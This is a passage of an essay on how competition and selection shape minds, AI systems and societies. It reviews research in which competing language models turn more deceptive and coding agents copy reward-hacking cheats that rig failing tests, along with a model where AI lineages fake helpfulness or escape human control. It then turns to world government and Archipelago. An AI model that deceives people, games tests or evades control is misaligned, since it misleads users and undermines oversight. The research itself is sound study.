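Carlsmith still would not risk letting the competition run, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be "really, really bad." The things people value might survive among power-maximizers only if they remained closely tied to power, and intense selection for one thing tends to separate it from everything else. He concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against power-maximizers, though the control this would involve frightens him.

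## An experiment and a model of competing AI systems

Researchers can test on a small scale whether selection for winning drives out something people value, even though they can't run Carlsmith's race between galaxies. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained AI models to compete for customers, votes and attention, and measured how the models' honesty changed. The title alludes to Alexander's essay on Moloch.

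### Three contests for an audience

El and Zou used two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales contest, a model wrote a pitch for a product based on its Amazon description. In the election contest, it turned the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a short campaign speech. In the social media contest, it wrote a post about a news article to get as many likes as possible. In all three contests, El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source.

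The model wrote two versions of its text for every product, candidate or article. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of twenty people, who read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. It based each person on a short character sketch, one of them describing Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. The second method, "text feedback", also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

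Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A third model, GPT-4o, checked each message for misconduct by answering a fixed question. For sales, the question covered claims that American consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic not in the source. Separate questions covered populist slogans in the speeches and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in the posts.

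El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The sales gain comes from Llama trained with the simpler method, but the rise in deception comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the elections, the gain comes from Llama and the misconduct from Qwen. The table below pairs results from the same model, always trained with text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of comparisons with the untrained one.

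| Contest | Model | Gain from training (points) | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
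| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in five of these six cases, but usually from a low level. Llama's deceptive pitches, for example, rose 14%, from about 23 in 1,024 to 27. Qwen's posts with invented numbers increased much more, from about 17 to 49. The exception was Llama's posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won hardly any more customers.

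El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by nearly a fifth on average. Disinformation in the elections was unchanged on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly. The tendency to exaggerate looks fairly robust, while some of the other effects depend on the audience.

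### What the audience could not check

The simulated customers had no product to inspect. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A real customer who received a different material could return the case or leave a bad review, and a rival candidate could expose an invented statistic. In the experiment, an appealing made-up claim had no such consequences. El and Zou accept that real users might reduce the problem by checking claims and penalising false ones.

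When people compared some of Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is good evidence that its persuasiveness carried over to people. But they also saw only the descriptions, so the test cannot show whether dishonest sellers would keep their customers.

It is also unclear how much of the misconduct came from rewarding the winner. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen versions, so further training of any kind might explain part of the change. Their measure of disinformation is also crude, because it counts correct numbers that the model remembered from elsewhere but misses false claims that contain no number.

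Later experiments support the general pattern. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining models became more deceptive even though training rewarded only better deals. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues used historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. An AI prosecutor had three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict. When training rewarded little except the change in the juror's belief, prosecutors facing a stubborn juror went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six.

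Wei and colleagues then deducted points for every kind of misconduct that another AI model found. This cut the number of forbidden tactics by more than half, but training then improved the prosecutors' persuasiveness much less. Teaching them to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly hardly changed their conduct, so they evidently needed an incentive to be honest more than help in telling true from false.

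An online shop cannot check every claim its sellers make. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop that had only customers' complaints to go on, some of them mistaken. Even when told to be honest, competing AI sellers invented 63–80% of the features they added to their listings, and AI buyers usually preferred padded listings to honest ones. When complaints about a seller rose above the level that mistakes alone would produce, the shop lowered the seller's rating, which reduced its sales.

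On its own, this penalty barely changed what the sellers wrote. It worked when the software running each seller also added a short note to the seller's instructions, prompting it to reconsider its recent behaviour. The software added this note only after the seller's rating had fallen. When sellers kept the note in memory, the two models that had invented the most reduced the invented share of the features they added to 16% and 20%. So a judge can improve contestants' conduct without seeing the truth directly, but the contestants have to connect their losses with what they did.

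### Cheating by imitation

Bad conduct can also spread among AI systems without retraining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to rig their programs to pass and to report impossible tasks. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, about a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

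Selection played no part in this, because the models' weights stayed fixed and cheating agents did not multiply faster than honest ones. The habit was also easy to lose. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if not. But if developers copied or trained on whichever agents scored highest, cheating that began through imitation could become permanent through selection.

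Warnings from other agents could sometimes stop cheating from spreading. In teams with one cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. Models also responded differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unclear how often such chains would start in ordinary work.

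### Helpfulness as insurance

Competition might favour good conduct if people gave more support to the AI systems that treated them well. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, the most important kind of support is repair after a breakdown.

The competitors are lineages, each consisting of running copies of an AI that share weights and infrastructure and inherit the same policy. In each round, a copy either helps people or puts everything it earns into making more copies. Helping reduces the number of copies it can make by a fraction *c*. In most rounds nothing goes wrong, and helpers fall behind. But with probability *p*, something all the copies depend on, such as their weights or power supply, fails, and they all stop together. People then repair some of them, favoring those that helped.

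Suppose that helping reduces a copy's output by a tenth and that a failure occurs in one round in fifty. People repair all the copies that help and no others, and each repaired copy leaves one successor. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure destroys it, while one whose copies all help makes 10% fewer copies in each normal round but survives every failure intact.

The most successful lineage has a fifth of its copies helping in any round. This works like insurance, since the lineage gives up only 2% of its growth in normal times and keeps a fifth of its copies after a failure. After a hundred rounds with two failures, it is about 170 times as large as the lineage that always helped. This result doesn't require any AI in the model to care about people or foresee a failure, because lineages that help too much or too little shrink relative to the others.

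### How much accuracy and dependence this takes

People will not always know which copies helped. Let *s* be the probability that they repair a helper and 1 − *s* the probability that they repair a copy that did not help. Let *a* be the AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of the repair that people can provide. If people offer only repairs, the share of copies that help in the most successful lineage is

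*p* ÷ *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) ÷ (2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows as people repair more of the wrong copies or as the AI becomes better at repairing itself, since both give the lineage protection it did not earn by helping.

With the numbers in the example, *s* has to exceed about 86% for any helping to continue, even if the AI cannot repair itself at all. With perfect accuracy, helping ends once self-repair reaches about 20% of human capacity, and with 95% accuracy it ends at about 13%. An AI could therefore lose its reason to help long before it could manage without people.

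A lineage might cross this limit by investing in its own repairs, which selection favours once they give more protection than helping does for the same sacrifice. It could also cross the limit by growing, because if people can provide only a fixed total amount of repair, a larger AI population gets less for each copy. A lineage with a self-repair capacity of 5% of the human level would pass the 20% limit after growing a little more than fourfold, even if its technology didn't improve.

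These limits assume that each copy decides independently whether to help, which lets a lineage mix the two policies. But the reason for insurance is that copies share weights and so fail together, and such copies may well act alike too. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each round. Under their formula, the limit on self-repair in the example is then about 0.6% of human capacity instead of 20%, even with perfect accuracy.

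Regular rewards are a more reliable solution than repairs. If people also give helpers enough extra resources in normal rounds to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. At 95% accuracy, the reward in the example would have to equal about 11% of a copy's normal output. Regular rewards would work even if failures were very rare.

Punishment is less straightforward. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, people cut the number of copies that an unhelpful AI may make, but judge 10% of cases wrongly. Real help reduces output by 10%, a convincing imitation reduces it by 15% and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Real help is the most successful policy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty does not deter unhelpful systems, and a larger one favours imitators, because judges sometimes punish real helpers by mistake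 but never catch a convincing fake.

Even when some helping persists, it may be too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of assumptions, all with no self-repair, and found enough helping in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal output raised this to 36%. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, since nobody knows realistic values for most of the inputs. Still, the comparison suggests that people should not rely on occasional repairs alone.

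### Why people may stop watching

Somebody has to find out which AI systems helped. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people are vigilant and do this, while others repair helpful and unhelpful systems equally often. If everyone benefits but only vigilant people make the effort, careless people do slightly better and gradually replace them. Vigilance, like the protection of playful minds in Bostrom's scenario, is then a public good, meaning that people who contribute nothing still benefit from it.

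The accuracy threshold makes this problem worse. Suppose that vigilant people never make a mistake and everyone else is right half the time. Overall accuracy then exceeds 86% only if vigilant people make up more than about 71% of the population. Below that share, the AI lineages have no incentive to help, so vigilant people put in the effort and get no benefit from it.

Vigilance can sustain itself if vigilant people keep enough of the benefit, perhaps because the AI systems they support serve them first. Even then, if too few people are vigilant at the start, vigilance can die out before AI systems become helpful enough to make it worthwhile.

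Lo and Zhao treat vigilance as an inherited trait, which would normally take many human generations to disappear. This seems the least realistic part of the model. Societies can pay inspectors out of taxes, so that careless people contribute too, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But institutions can decay much faster than inherited traits. A government could cut an inspection budget in a single year, and voters might not notice the loss while the AI systems trained under the old rules still behaved well.

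### Judges and survivors

El and Zou's experiment and Lo and Zhao's model have different outcomes largely because of what people know when they reward AI systems. El and Zou's simulated audience rewarded appealing words and could not see whether they were true. In Lo and Zhao's model, people have some knowledge of how AI systems behaved and can reward them for it. Similarly, Boudry's dog breeders could select for friendliness because they saw how their dogs treated people, whereas if they had chosen from photographs, they might have bred good-looking but aggressive dogs.

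Both works therefore give some support to bounded contests with a well-informed judge, but less to contests without a judge. In a race to settle space, the prize goes to whoever arrives first, and no customer or voter can withhold it from a civilisation that behaved badly on the way. A similar situation arises in Lo and Zhao's model when AI systems can repair themselves and people's approval no longer affects their growth.

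Neither work tests minds that compete for their own survival. In El and Zou's training, the competition was between paragraphs written by the same model. Lo and Zhao's lineages can die out, but they need not want anything for the equations to apply. An AI that wanted to survive could work on its ability to repair itself as soon as it understood its position, or try to influence the people who judged it, without waiting for selection to change it. Lo and Zhao mention that more capable systems might anticipate selection in this way, but they do not model this.

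## A single authority that guards against harmful selection

Bostrom's singleton would make good conduct advantageous across a whole civilisation, as well-informed people do in Lo and Zhao's model. It would change the conditions for reproducing so that minds that enjoy life no longer lose out to minds that only work.

One alternative, preventing joyless minds from ever appearing, would require a static society in which nobody could experiment, because minds change as they learn. Bostrom finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he sees no practical and ethical way of removing them from the population.

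The authority would therefore have to accept that such minds exist but remove their advantage. Bostrom argues that this would not mean propping up the weak, because a society's laws and customs already help determine who counts as strong. For example, a talented thief does well only in a society that doesn't punish theft.

### Taxing an advantage away

The simplest policy would be to ban stripped-down minds, but Bostrom expects a ban to be expensive because these minds might be the best at many jobs. Many of them would also be harmless. People benefit from other species that don't compete with them, and robots that felt nothing might produce enough wealth to leave everyone else with more. Bostrom cares mainly about the total resources held by minds that enjoy life, rather than their share of all resources. He would tax other minds, subsidise the ones he wants to protect, and ban only the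 most dangerous types.

Suppose that lean minds, which only work, grow by 3% in each round of copying and playful minds grow by 2%. A tax that took a third of what lean minds spend on new copies would slow their growth to 2%, so neither type would gain on the other. The authority could tax less if it gave the money to playful minds. With equal numbers of each type and the same cost per copy, a tax of one sixth would make both grow by 2.5%.

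The authority would also have to find everyone who owed the tax. Suppose that one mind in a million escaped the tax and grew by 3% a round while all the others grew by 2%. Its descendants would become a majority after about 1,400 rounds, or a little under four years if a round took a day. Halfway through, they would be about one mind in a thousand. The authority would have time to act, but only if it watched very small groups closely.

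A single authority would have to guard against harmful selection indefinitely. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each century, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. If that risk instead halved every century, its chance of ever failing would stay below 0.2%.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton spreading through space could reduce the risk of defection by giving all settlers a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. As technology improved, the checks on each new generation would become stricter, so the chance of a defection would approach zero. The singleton could delay settling space until these safeguards were possible.

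The authority would not need to run daily life. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is almost undetectable to the inhabitants. It could permit new ways of living because it could still intervene if one became dangerous. Such an authority might forbid very little, but it would still have to know how fast every lineage was growing and why.

### Assadi's three conditions

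Assadi treats world government as one of three things that could stop competition from determining the course of history. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers agree to give up some advantage and enforce the agreement themselves. The third is a defensive advantage so strong that a society can ignore its rivals without losing its territory or way of life. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of these.

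A world government could form by consent or by conquest. The largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%.

Rivals can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the scheme themselves. Rival powers might do something similar with "treaty bots", robots they build together to enforce an agreement, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a cheat in software for checking nuclear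 disarmament. The winning program appeared to work correctly but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Some foragers in the Andaman Islands had the third kind of protection. They kept their way of life while farmers elsewhere were replacing foragers, because for a long time no farmers had ships that could reach them.

Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen:

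*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. As an illustration, values of 60%, 70% and 50% give a lower limit of 21%. These figures apply only if humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first. If there is a 10% chance that one of these happens, the limit falls to about 19%.

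Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the danger. The formula's second and third probabilities are the chances that a protection is absent in a world where the earlier ones have already failed. These may be high, since powers that could not form a government may also be bad at keeping treaties. If the first probability is 20% and the other two are 60% and 50%, the limit is 6%, compared with 0.8% if all three are 20%. To dismiss the danger, a person has to be confident that at least one protection would hold even where the others had failed.

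The true probability could be much higher than the lower limit, because a world government might never use its power or might collapse. In the first example, there is a 40% chance of a world government. If half of those governments failed in one of these ways and nothing took their place, the probability would rise from 21% to 41%.

Assadi is also unsure how much anyone could do about this. If competition matters mainly because leaders have so little control over history, today's leaders should doubt that they can change its course.

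### What a guardian would leave of a contest

Assadi distinguishes planned from unplanned competition, and a guardian could still set up the planned kind, such as markets and elections. Their stakes would be real as long as the guardian was not prepared to undo the results.

A firm that went bankrupt would pass this test. An authority that wanted good products at low prices would have good reason to let bad firms fail. The owners of a failed firm would lose their business, and the winning owners would gain customers but pay a tax if they used their profits to multiply too fast.

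The policy would, however, undo the results of competition between groups. Suppose that playful minds own half of all bakeries and lean minds begin to win their customers. If the authority raises the subsidy to playful minds whenever they lose customers, individual playful bakers can still be ruined, but the subsidy protects them as a group. Each baker would still have a real rivalry with the one across the street, but the authority would already have fixed the result of the contest between the two ways of life.

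An election is harder to assess. Under a guardian with fixed basic laws, the losing party could still forfeit office, budgets and policies it cared about. But a party that wanted to abolish the tax on lean minds could not do so even if it won every vote. If the singleton were a democratic world republic, voters could abolish the tax and end the protection it provides, and a few years without it might be enough to make the decision irreversible. It is hard to see how elections could have the highest stakes while the safeguard remained permanent.

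If the guardian always interrupted a duel before either fighter died, the duel would become a bounded contest, in which the fighters might lose blood or reputation but not their lives. This would disappoint anyone who thought a victory was worth having only if the fighters risked death. But a guardian concerned only with selection would have little reason to interrupt, because one death hardly changes a large population, provided the winner does not take the loser's property and fill it with copies of themselves. To stop the duel, the guardian would need some further aim, such as protecting people from their own choices.

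A narrow guardian could therefore permit severe personal losses and would mainly limit growth. That limit would still matter a great deal to contestants who competed to found a dynasty or see their own kind spread.

### Hanson's opposite warning

Hanson fears that such an authority would remove competitive pressure that societies need. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change in a culture's values that competition between cultures no longer corrects. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he distinguishes practices that individuals can change alone from rules that a whole group has to share. An employee can try a new way of working, but usually can't ignore the company's rules on keeping records. Those rules improve mainly because companies with bad ones lose to companies with better ones. Hanson thinks norms about marriage, children and work improve the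 same way, through competition between whole cultures.

*Our Big Oops*, Hanson's short statement of the theory, explains why this process worked better three centuries ago. There were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and famine, war or disease soon destroyed those that adopted harmful customs. Their surroundings changed slowly, and they resisted change. Since then, nation states have merged these cultures into a few hundred, and the world's elites have come to share much the same values. Cultures now rarely die. The economy changes far faster, and activists keep changing norms for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the culture will survive.

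Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, until insular religious groups with large families take over. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if they kept doubling every twenty years, they would number eight billion in just under 300 years.

Better government could make value drift worse, because it could keep a society running with less of the competition that limits drift. Hanson suggests in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that past societies had so much competition partly because their governments were too weak to replace it. If governments differed, those with useful goals would eventually prevail, though perhaps after a painful transition.

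A world government would have no such competitors. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers one that uses futarchy, Hanson's proposed system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets help select the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might block every rival while the population shrank towards extinction in comfort, without losing a war or going hungry. For example, if women averaged 1.5 children and 2.1 were needed to replace each generation, a population of eight billion would fall to about 280 million after ten generations and fewer than ten million after twenty.

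Hanson still can't think of a more promising cure for drift than competent government. In the interview, he proposes a futarchy with a goal that people could treat as sacred and that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people live in space as soon as possible. People might make sacrifices for such a goal that they would refuse to make just to prevent drift.

Even a government with good goals might decay. *Will World Government Rot?* compares it with large software systems, which programmers patch until every part depends on every other and they have to start again from scratch. Legal codes also grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Whole industries and ecosystems usually keep renewing themselves because new firms and species replace old ones. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would decay or renew itself, and asks whether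 keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

Parts of the theory are doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, finds the forecast of collapsing innovation especially weak. The forecast rests on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and the economist behind one of those models says its results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could also replace the missing innovators. He adds that AI systems would probably learn their norms from human culture, and so might drift with it unless people let them develop their own norms.

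Hanson's definition of failure is also a problem. He calls a culture maladaptive if its behaviour makes it shrink or disappear, but Bostrom argues that the fastest-growing way of life may not be worth having. Hanson answers that a lineage which dies out can't achieve anything else it values. This is a good reason to avoid extinction, but it does not require a culture to grow as fast as its rivals, particularly if a guardian restrains them. A world authority could also track a falling population directly and respond before a rival takes over. It would find it much harder to notice a slow loss of honesty or curiosity, especially if its own officials shared the change.

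### China and Europe

The history of large empires may offer some evidence on whether a lack of rivals makes a society stagnate. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, reviews the historian Walter Scheidel's version of an argument that goes back to Montesquieu and Hume. In the first centuries AD, Rome and Han China were both large empires with professional officials and standing armies. Both collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunified China in the sixth century, but no one rebuilt an empire across Europe. Scheidel argues that the resulting competition between states was necessary for Western Europe's later economic rise, which left China far behind after 1750.

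For much of history, China was the most economically developed part of the world, and it was usually unified. Any advantage Europe gained from division took more than a thousand years to appear, which is a problem for a simple version of this argument.

Division may also have helped for reasons other than rivalry. Koyama explains that European rulers were bad at raising taxes and so had to bargain with their nobles, which helped produce representative institutions. The Catholic Church played rulers off against one another and weakened tribal kinship networks. Rival states with strong despots would have none of these benefits, but a world government that had to bargain with its subjects might have some.

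Historians also disagree about why Europe stayed divided. China is more mountainous than Europe, which weakens the popular explanation that mountains and coastlines kept Europe's states apart. Whatever kept Europe divided may also have made it richer in some other way, and with only two main cases, it is hard to separate the possible causes.

Rivalry also made European states keep larger armies relative to their populations. Koyama estimates that around 1700 Qing China had 800,000 soldiers in a population of 150 million, or about 0.5%. France at war had 400,000 in a population of 20 million, or 2%, and Sweden reached 8.5% before its military power collapsed. At the French rate, China would have had three million soldiers.

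Rivalry also does not necessarily last. Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years in which it grew from an Italian city into a Mediterranean power, and by the end it had no equal in the region. *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, Peretto and Furukawa, 2023) models farming states that take land from one another. The outcome depends on how much land a larger population can win. Suppose one state has four times as many people as its neighbour. If it can hold only twice as much land, its people have less land each than the neighbour's, so its population grows more slowly and the neighbour catches up. If it can hold eight times as much, its people have more land each, and it keeps growing until it has absorbed the neighbour.

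The comparison moderately supports the idea that rivals can help a society keep learning. It can't show what would happen without rivals, because imperial China always had neighbours. Chu and colleagues' model also suggests that people who reject a world authority to preserve competition may still end up with a single ruler they did not design.

### The costs and the defenders' replies

Carlsmith favours limits on power-maximizers but acknowledges that such limits might bring totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence, sameness and the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out. He compares the policy to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him.

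Tyranny is the gravest of these risks. In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have trouble finding loyal successors because, to keep up with freer countries, they have to expose future leaders to outside ideas that weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that a global regime could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even make it more secure. A Cato Institute article objects that people harmed by a world government could not move out of its reach, and that its voters would be even less informed than national voters.

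Bostrom accepts much of this. When one state goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its citizens an example to follow, and a bad singleton would face none of these checks. He replies that a singleton could be democratic, and that one created by agreement might share its benefits more fairly than one created by whichever state or company first gained an overwhelming lead. This is persuasive only if some singleton is likely to form anyway, and Bostrom thinks the odds are better than even. Even then, it supports designing the authority carefully more than it supports creating it soon.

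To prevent stagnation, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain many different societies. This answers part of Hanson's warning. Hanson thinks it would help to split the world into small, insular groups with deep cultural differences, but he doubts that anyone could enforce the split. A world authority is one of the few bodies that might. But variety would correct mistakes only if failing societies shrank or changed, so the authority would have to let some of them fail. It would be most likely to interfere with a society whose success embarrassed it.

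Defenders have a weaker answer to the charge of monopoly. Bostrom points out that a machine need not share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. But people living under a monopoly would also find it hard to judge, because they could not tell whether another authority would have provided security with less surveillance or lower taxes.

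Carlsmith also doubts that an authority could stop selection within its own borders. Selection acts on minds, firms, ideas and institutions, and he isn't sure what it would mean to stop all of it, or whether anyone could do so without also ending growth and learning. Bostrom can reply that the authority need only counter changes that threaten its basic laws or reduce the resources of the minds it protects, and that it can wait until such a change appears.

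That reply works for changes among the people the authority governs, but selection would also act on the authority itself. A department that exaggerated a threat might get a larger budget than one that reported it accurately. Officials who enjoyed power might be promoted slightly more often. After enough promotions, the people responsible for noticing harmful selection could themselves be products of it, and they might see nothing wrong with it.

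An artificial guardian with fixed goals might avoid this, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the goals. A human guardian would need inhabitants who could resist it, much as strong losing parties restrain the winners in Przeworski's model. But any group strong enough to resist a bad guardian might also be able to refuse to pay a good one's tax.

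## Communities that anyone may leave

A guardian is easier to trust if it has little to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines one that mainly keeps the peace between communities and makes sure that people can leave them. In his story, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to support itself there. Conservative Christians settle one island and social justice activists another. People who want to lose weight start a community where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Each group writes a charter setting out its ideals and its system of government, which may be anything from direct democracy to absolute monarchy. It then invites only people who agree with the charter.

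The wizard then unites the communities under a single government, UniGov, which has a short list of powers:

- It forbids war between communities. They all contribute to one military, which stops anyone who tries to invade a neighbour.
- It stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for example through carbon emissions, and can use the military if they refuse.
- It lets each community decide how much outside media and technology to admit, and prevents others from imposing more.
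- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket to another community, and punishes attempts to hold people back.
- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities.
- It taxes people who take a community's benefits and then move away to avoid paying for them.

If anyone tries to stop a person from leaving, by threatening her family or keeping her from reaching a UniGov embassy, UniGov burns the city and salts its fields, though Alexander may not mean this entirely seriously. The class for children includes directions to the nearest UniGov representative and a list of places to go. The list starts with the capital, which UniGov runs itself and which admits anyone, and ends with a reminder that a large enough group can have a ship and start its own community.

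The tax on leavers deals with parents who move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, then go home once their children have grown up. Alexander first suggests that they keep paying the community they left. But a lesbian who fled a Christian community would then have to subsidise the people who oppressed her, so he suggests that UniGov keep the money instead.

### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's weaker centre

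Nozick proposed a similar arrangement forty years earlier in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Alexander acknowledges the resemblance but may not have borrowed the idea. In what appears to be an earlier version of the essay, he recalls inventing Archipelago as an online role-playing game before he knew of Nozick's proposal. About two dozen people joined, and one tried to recreate Plato's Republic. The game faded after a year or so, when a couple of major players left at once. Alexander had given himself absolute power in the game and admits he shaped its history more than some players liked.

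Nozick starts from how different people are. He asks readers to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, among many others, all living in any one utopia ever described. Even if a single kind of community were best for everyone, he doubts that a planner could work out what it was. He would rather let people try many communities and abandon or change the ones they dislike. This works like a filter, with an advantage over biological evolution, because people can remember a way of life that failed and try it again when conditions change.

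The framework needs a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's people or property, to settle disputes and to enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick leaves several problems open, including what leavers owe for their education, what property they may take and how children should learn about other places. UniGov has more powers than Nozick's "minimal state" largely because Alexander tries to answer these questions. Nozick also thinks a free system would let people give up the right to leave by selling themselves into slavery, whereas Alexander wants UniGov to help anyone leave as soon as they decide to.

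The political theorist Chandran Kukathas prefers a weaker centre. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy of authorities above them. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that Kukathas would let communities treat their members illiberally as long as the members could leave. Kukathas cares more about letting people follow their consciences than about making them question their beliefs. He gives the example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little of the outside world but has a family, friends, a skill and a religion. The fisherman may have more interest in protecting his beliefs from challenge than in examining them.

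Kukathas (2001) had already set out the difficulty with any such system by comparing two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force except in self-defence or on behalf of a victim who asks for help. Nobody has to send back anyone who escapes from an oppressive community, but outsiders may not break in to look for people who want to escape. Some communities could therefore keep slaves. In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may intervene wherever a community takes away people's freedom without their consent. A court then has to decide what freedom requires, and Kukathas expects powerful groups to capture it. *Two constructions of libertarianism* (Kukathas, 2009) concludes that the Federation is arguably the better choice.

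UniGov falls between the two. It enforces one freedom, the freedom to leave, and lets communities restrict most others. A powerful community would therefore gain less control by capturing UniGov than by capturing the Union's court, but UniGov must still decide what counts as preventing someone from leaving.

### What the communities compete for

Communities in Archipelago compete for members. An unpopular one can empty without being conquered, and its members can start again elsewhere. The rivalry is bounded, but its stakes are real, because the last inhabitants of a dying settlement may lose their neighbours, their school and a way of life that nobody will revive. Kukathas would not rescue the settlement for its own sake. He denies that local or national communities are especially worth preserving (quoted in Kavalski 2005, *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago*). Alexander, who is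 less strict, mentions in passing that richer communities could pay taxes to help poorer ones. This might keep some failing communities alive, as states keep some of Kornai's firms alive.

The threat of departure should make rulers behave better. Alexander imagines factory owners who lose their workers to a communally owned factory down the road and decide they had better allow unions. Nozick describes the same process as bidding. If a person's presence is worth 100 to each of several communities and the first offers 60, a second gains by offering 80. The offers rise until the person receives about 100.

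Nozick's reasoning also implies that no community gains by admitting someone who takes more than they give. A person with expensive medical needs might be free to leave any island in the archipelago but find that only the capital will let them in.

Communities also grow by raising children and keeping them. Suppose that each member has *b* children on average, that a share *h* of these children stay, and that *a* newcomers arrive for each member. From one generation to the next, membership changes by a factor of

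*b* × *h* + *a*.

In a pleasant community where couples have two children, *b* is 1. If nine-tenths of the children stay and three newcomers arrive for every ten members, the community grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. In a stricter community where couples have six children, *b* is 3. If four in ten of the children leave and nobody joins, it grows by a factor of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The stricter community grows faster even though many of the people who know it best leave, and some of them may join the pleasant one.

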